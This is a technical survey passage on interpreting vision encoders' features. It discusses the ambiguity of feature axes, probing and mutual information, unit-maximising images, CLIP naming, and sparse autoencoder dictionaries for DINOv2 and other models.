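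Training an encoder to match images with captions does little to reward encoding exact positions or distances, since captions rarely mention them. This may be partly why SigLIP's features gave worse reconstructions than those of SigLIP2, which had additional training tasks. How these encoders compare with supervised classifiers is less clear. Reizinger and colleagues tested supervised networks on properties that people had annotated, while Zhou and colleagues tested self-supervised ones on distance, so we can't use their scores to rank the objectives. A fair comparison would require training the same architecture on the same photographs with labels, with captions and with neither, then fitting the same decoders to each.

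A test of what an encoder's features contain would have to compare several layers. In DINOv2, distance and surface orientation were easiest to read from the middle layers and became harder to read towards the end, while decoders that label each part of the scene by object type improved in the later layers. Testing only the final features can therefore underestimate how much information an encoder holds about a scene's geometry.

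## What individual directions in feature space mean

Linear decoders can use an encoder's features to recover an object's size or its distance from the camera, but we can't infer from this what any single feature means. Interpretability researchers would like to attach a word such as "stripes" to one coordinate of the feature vector, or to some other direction in feature space. They first need a reason to prefer one set of directions over another.

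### The outputs do not determine the axes

Let A be any invertible matrix with d rows and d columns. If we replace the encoder f by Af and the head's weights W by WA⁻¹, then

(WA⁻¹)(Af(x)) + b = Wf(x) + b

so every logit stays the same for every image. The new encoder is injective exactly when the old one is, because A has an inverse.

For example, let z₁ measure stripes and z₂ measure grass, and let the logits be

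zebra = z₁ and meadow = z₂

Suppose a classifier's features z₁ and z₂ measure stripes and grass, and it uses them directly as its logits. A photograph with features (3, 1) then gets logits 3 and 1. A second encoder could output z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead, giving the same photograph features (4, 2). A head that computes half their sum and half their difference would recover the logits 3 and 1. The second encoder's first feature means "stripes or grass", and its second means "more stripes than grass". The two classifiers agree on every image, so we cannot tell from their outputs which description of the features is right. A linear change of features like this one can turn any direction into a coordinate axis. If it stretches some directions more than others, it can also change which images are nearest neighbours in feature space.

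ResNet-50's architecture limits this choice of axes. Its final ReLU makes every feature zero or positive, so z₁ − z₂ can't be a feature, because it is negative whenever a photograph has more grass than stripes. A change of axes that works for every possible input to the ReLU can only reorder the features and multiply each by a positive number. The 2,048 coordinates therefore have a special role in ResNet-50's computation, but a single coordinate can still respond to several unrelated patterns.

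The final LayerNorm of a vision transformer restricts the axes much less. The head can absorb the LayerNorm's learned scales and shifts. The remaining normalisation works the same way in many sets of axes, because any rotation that keeps the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed gives the same result whether we apply it before or after normalising.

Training can also favour certain axes. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which changes when the axes are stretched but not when they are rotated. Adam bases each weight's step on that weight's own past gradients, so training in rotated axes would generally produce a different network. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, most of the evidence that networks hold information in individual units is indirect, such as unusually large activations in a few units.

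Sparsity is another possible criterion for choosing axes. If few photographs contain both stripes and grass, most of the first encoder's feature vectors contain a zero, while few of the second encoder's do. Choosing the axes that give the most zeros then recovers stripes and grass. This works only if the patterns of interest occur separately.

### Why the presence of information is weak evidence

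If an encoder is injective on a finite set of images, a lookup table can match each image's feature vector to the image. A decoder with this table can read out any property of the images, such as a dog's breed or whether the 500th pixel value is odd, even if the encoder's weights are random.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* leads to the same conclusion in another way. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats decoding as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

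I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) measures how uncertain the value of T is, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. With an injective encoder, R identifies the image, so H(T | R) = 0 and I(T; R) = H(T) for every property T of the image. If T is the image itself and there are four equally likely images, the mutual information is 2 bits, whether the encoder groups them by object or gives each one a random vector.

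In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) describe a version of this result for sentences as unintuitive. *Conditional probing* (2021) illustrates the result with encryption. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, although hardly anyone could name the topic from the encrypted version. In this sense, raw pixels contain all the information about dogs that any encoder could extract. If the sketched proof of injectivity is correct, the features that a randomly initialised vision transformer computes from 8-bit images in exact arithmetic also contain all of this information.

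One remedy is to restrict the decoder. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) measures V-information, the information that a chosen family of decoders can extract. If the decoders are all linear, encryption can destroy most of this information, and a good encoder can provide more of it than the pixels do. *Conditional probing* measures what a representation adds to a baseline, which for images could be the pixels.

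Interventions on a network face the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines a common test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm:

1. An invertible function, the alignment map, rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm.
2. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies those coordinates from one run to the other.
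3. The inverse map turns the result back into activations, and the network continues from there.
4. The test succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

The paper proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task can be aligned with every network that solves it. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the inputs are countable, that every layer is injective on them, and that each layer has activations leading to every output. The set of 8-bit images is finite, so it is countable. As with the lookup table, injectivity matters because it lets the map identify the input from the activations and compute whatever the algorithm needs.

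In experiments, a nonlinear map fitted an algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task, which was to name which of two people receives an object. The map failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training set. As the language model's training progressed, simpler maps sufficed, and linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. A simple map that works on new inputs is therefore better evidence than a complex one that works only on familiar inputs, but the paper offers no rule for how much complexity is acceptable.

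### What four methods take in and give out

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Features and labels for a chosen property | A direction for the property and an accuracy |
| Unit maximisation | A network and one of its units | Images that strongly activate the unit |
| Naming through CLIP | A unit's activations on many images and a list of words | The word that fits best |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many feature vectors or tokens, without labels | A dictionary of directions, and a few active ones for each vector |

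Only the linear probe requires the researcher to label examples of a property in advance, so it can miss properties that nobody thought to test. The researcher still has to interpret the outputs of the other methods.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear decoder trained on frozen features. Researchers keep it simple so that high accuracy reflects how the encoder arranged the information. But with 2,048 features, a linear probe can fit any labels for 2,049 images whose features are in general position, so only its accuracy on new images is informative. A second probe trained on random labels can show how much the first could have memorised.

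A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the property moves the features. If the first feature is the property plus noise and the second is the same noise alone, the best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But changing the property changes only the first feature, so it moves the features along (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to a feature vector would also change the second feature, which doesn't depend on the property.

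Zhou and colleagues restricted the features to the top k directions of a distance probe, which had the same effect as replacing the probe's weight matrix with a rank-k approximation. Their finding that a few dozen directions are enough is therefore about the probe's weights.

The control with random directions is a weak comparison for the main result. The probe received 4,096 numbers from four layers, so projecting onto 32 random directions keeps on average less than 1% of a vector's squared length. The original probe would probably fail on that projection even if the information were spread evenly across all directions.

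The stability check is stronger evidence. Zhou and colleagues trained the DINOv2 probe from three random starting points, and the subspaces spanned by its top directions had a similarity above 0.93 for up to 16 directions. The main directions are therefore reproducible. The similarity was low from about 64 directions onwards, so the directions that add the last bit of accuracy are not reproducible.

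They also measured each layer's contribution to the probe, defined as its share of the probe's squared weights. In DINOv2, layers 12 and 18 of 24 accounted for over 72% and the last layer for about 10%, while the contributions in MAE and iBOT were more even. This measure depends on the scale of the features as well as their content, because features twice as large need only half the weight.

### Images that maximise a unit

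One way to find out what a unit responds to is to start from noise and adjust the pixels to raise the unit's activation, usually while favoring natural-looking images. The result is one image, but many different images may activate the unit almost as strongly.

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, search for several images at once. They maximise

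(sum of activations) + α (sum of log-probabilities) + λ (smallest distance between any two images)

The log-probabilities come from a model of natural images, and the distance is between activations in the preceding convolutional layer. For each unit, λ is the largest value that keeps the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

A single image that maximises a unit's response doesn't show which changes the unit tolerates. One study instead generated several such images for each unit, adding a term to the objective that pushed the images apart. It examined units in VGG-19's convolutional layers, not the final feature vector. In one layer of 256 units, the term increased the smallest distance between images at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold for some units. Units with random weights allowed much less variety, so this tolerance is largely a result of training. One unit responded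 to a dark grid on a lighter background, whatever the lines' position or orientation. Another responded to a circular shape in a fixed position but tolerated changes in its colour and size.

The pictures can also mislead in a more basic way, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) is devoted to how unreliable they are. Suppose a unit computes

D(x) + 10 N(x)

where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an image looks like a dog, and N runs from 0 to 1 and detects a certain pattern of static that never occurs in photographs. The unit is a perfect dog detector on photographs, but the image that maximises it contains static. A preference for natural images may fix this, but then part of the picture comes from that preference. Looking at the photographs that activate the unit most is a useful check, although they often have several things in common.

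A unit can also respond to unrelated patterns, such as cat faces and car wheels. A single search finds whichever pattern activates the unit more strongly. A diverse set of images may reveal both, but the researcher must still decide whether the images show variations of one pattern or separate patterns.

### Naming units through CLIP

CLIP scores how well a word fits an image, so a program can use it to suggest a name for a unit. The program records the unit's activations on many photographs, then chooses the word whose CLIP scores correlate best with them. Suppose a unit's activations on four photographs are 9, 8, 1 and 0. If the scores for "stripes" are 0.30, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.14, their correlation with the activations is almost 1. If the scores for "zebra" are 0.35, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11, the correlation is only 0.60, so the program chooses "stripes".

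The list of words limits the result, because some word always fits best, even if none fits well. The photographs also limit it, because the program cannot distinguish "striped" from "zebra" if every striped object in them is a zebra. CLIP's errors affect the name too, as they do in the SING experiments.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once. It takes a vector z, which can be a feature vector or a patch token, and computes a list of codes a, one for each direction in its dictionary. From these codes it rebuilds the vector:

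a = ReLU(Q(z − m) + t)

ẑ = m + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the matrix Q, the lists m and t, and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on. In the standard version, it minimises the average of

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most codes to zero. The directions have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest codes.

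The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis that a vector is approximately a sum of a few directions from a large, nearly perpendicular set, each with its own meaning. A 768-dimensional space has room for many such directions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in which every pair is at least 86° apart.

Sparse autoencoders do not remove the ambiguity in the choice of axes. If we rotate the features and the dictionary together, the loss stays the same. If we stretch the features along some directions, errors in those directions add more to the loss, so training may find a different dictionary, even though a matching change to the head keeps every logit the same. A dictionary with low loss therefore describes the features compactly, but the classifier may not use its directions.

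### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's tokens for 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. The autoencoder described each token, a vector of 768 numbers, using at most about 8 of 32,000 directions, and reproduced more than 88% of the variance. The remaining variance, less than 12%, could still affect a head's output, because a head can give a large weight to a direction along which the features vary little.

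To find out which directions a task uses, they put the dictionary into the formula for a linear head. If wᵢ is the head's row for class i, direction dₖ contributes on average

(average of aₖ) × (wᵢ·dₖ)

to the logit for that class. Apart from the rebuilding error, this is exact. DINOv2 itself learned without labels, so the result describes heads that researchers trained on its features afterwards.

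Classification heads used a wide range of directions, which may be partly because they have more outputs. For segmentation, which labels each part of a scene, the 50 most important directions were all active along object outlines. The important directions for estimating distance responded to perspective lines, shadows, or changes in fine texture.

Many classes also had an important direction that was active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues masked parts of the image at random, using 8,000 masked versions for each explanation, and found that the direction's activity depended mainly on the object itself, so it wasn't a background detector. They interpret it as "not the object, but the object exists", though they allow that it may just be evidence about the object spread over other tokens. The head receives the average of the patch tokens, so a direction contributes equally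 wherever it is active. A heat map of the direction's activity would highlight the background rather than the object that causes the activity.

Some pairs of directions in the dictionary were almost opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. The autoencoder's codes cannot be negative, so it needs two directions to describe the two ends of one scale. Counting directions can therefore overstate the number of separate properties.

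Fel and colleagues also doubt that a direction is always the right unit of meaning. Many of their directions were more similar to each other than the hypothesis predicts. They propose instead that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few landmark points such as "rabbit" or "brown". Attention naturally produces such averages, and they found that about ten landmarks per image could rebuild its tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder did. They present the proposal only as a working hypothesis. One cannot tell from the final tokens alone which shapes the network combined, because different shapes can add up to the same one. For example, adding every point of one triangle to every point of its mirror image gives a hexagon, but adding the points of three line segments can give the same hexagon.

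### Dictionaries differ between training runs

If a dictionary listed the network's true features, retraining it should produce the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, autoencoders that each had about 131,000 directions and differed only in their random starting weights shared 30% of those directions. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than those with the standard penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses.

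*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) finds that the directions which reappear between runs contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the network's predictions. The other directions have little effect individually, but they belong to low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear.

Three directions 120° apart in a plane can describe any vector in it as a non-negative combination of at most two of them. They still can if we rotate all three by 60°. Two training runs may therefore find different directions but the same plane, in which case only the plane is stable across runs.

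Fel and colleagues make dictionary directions more reproducible by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real tokens. This keeps the directions close to the data, but greater reproducibility does not necessarily make them easier to understand.

### Can people understand the directions?

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written explanation of a dictionary direction predicts when that direction is active. The researchers cut images into 16 squares and had one model describe each square. A language model then read the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activated a direction, and wrote an explanation such as "water". Using only this explanation and the descriptions of squares from other images, it predicted the activations for five more strongly activating images and five random ones. The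 score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

They tested three types of autoencoder on patch tokens from DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised vision transformer, using three datasets. The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and dataset. A direction's monosemanticity score is higher if the images that activate it resemble each other.

| Autoencoder | Codes active | Variance reproduced | Explanation score | Monosemanticity score |
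|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 95.7% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 94.4% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit (picks directions one at a time) | 0.8% | 95.0% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three types of autoencoder rebuilt the tokens well, but their explanations predicted the activations poorly or moderately. Matching pursuit has the best explanation score but the worst monosemanticity score, so the two measures of interpretability rank the types differently. Across all 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues found that neither measure correlated strongly with any other. The sparsest autoencoders tended to have the most similar directions, whereas the linear representation hypothesis predicts that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions occur together.

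In one test, shuffling the descriptions lowered the score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the method measures something real. In a survey, the language model's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the survey covered only two directions and 14 images.

A direction with a low score may still have a meaning. The descriptions may omit what it responds to, or the language model's explanation may be poor. The standard autoencoders were also hardly sparse, with half their codes active, compared with about 0.025% in the dictionary of Fel and colleagues. The low scores may therefore not apply to that dictionary.

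### What a classifier can reveal and what it uses

Changing the features along a direction in a linear head's null space does not change the logits, even if a probe can accurately read a property from that direction. Suppose one feature measures stripes, another measures whether the animal is on the left, and the zebra logit is twice the stripes feature. A probe can read the animal's position perfectly, but removing the position feature does not change the zebra logit.

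Removing a probe's direction can also make a classifier seem to use a property that it ignores. Suppose that in the probe's training photographs, zebras are always on the left and other animals on the right, so the stripe and position features are (1, 1) for zebras and (−1, −1) for other animals. A probe for position may then give both features equal weight. Removing its direction from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0). The zebra logit falls from 2 to 0 because the removal also erases the stripe feature, which is the only one the classifier uses. Training the probe on photographs with zebras on both sides would prevent this error.

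| Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts a property from the features | A decoder of that type can read the property |
| The same probe fails after the removal of some directions | The probe relied on those directions |
| Masking part of an image changes the activity along a direction | That part of the image affects the direction |
| Changing a direction changes the classifier's output | The output depends on that direction |
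| Copying a direction's value from another image changes the output as predicted, including on new images | The classifier uses the direction in roughly the way proposed |

The interventions of Zhou and colleagues belong in the second row, because they measured the output of their own probe. The masking experiment of Fel and colleagues belongs in the third row, while their formula for a linear head shows what that head uses. Wang and Lu replaced activations and let the rest of the classifier run, so they tested what the classifier itself uses.

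A change in the output only partly explains what a direction means. Almost any large enough step outside the null space changes some logit, so researchers should compare the effect with that of random steps of the same length. The edited vector may also lie outside the encoder's range, in which case the response may have little to do with real images. At earlier layers, the absence of an effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Editing both copies together would reveal this, but researchers must first find the second copy.
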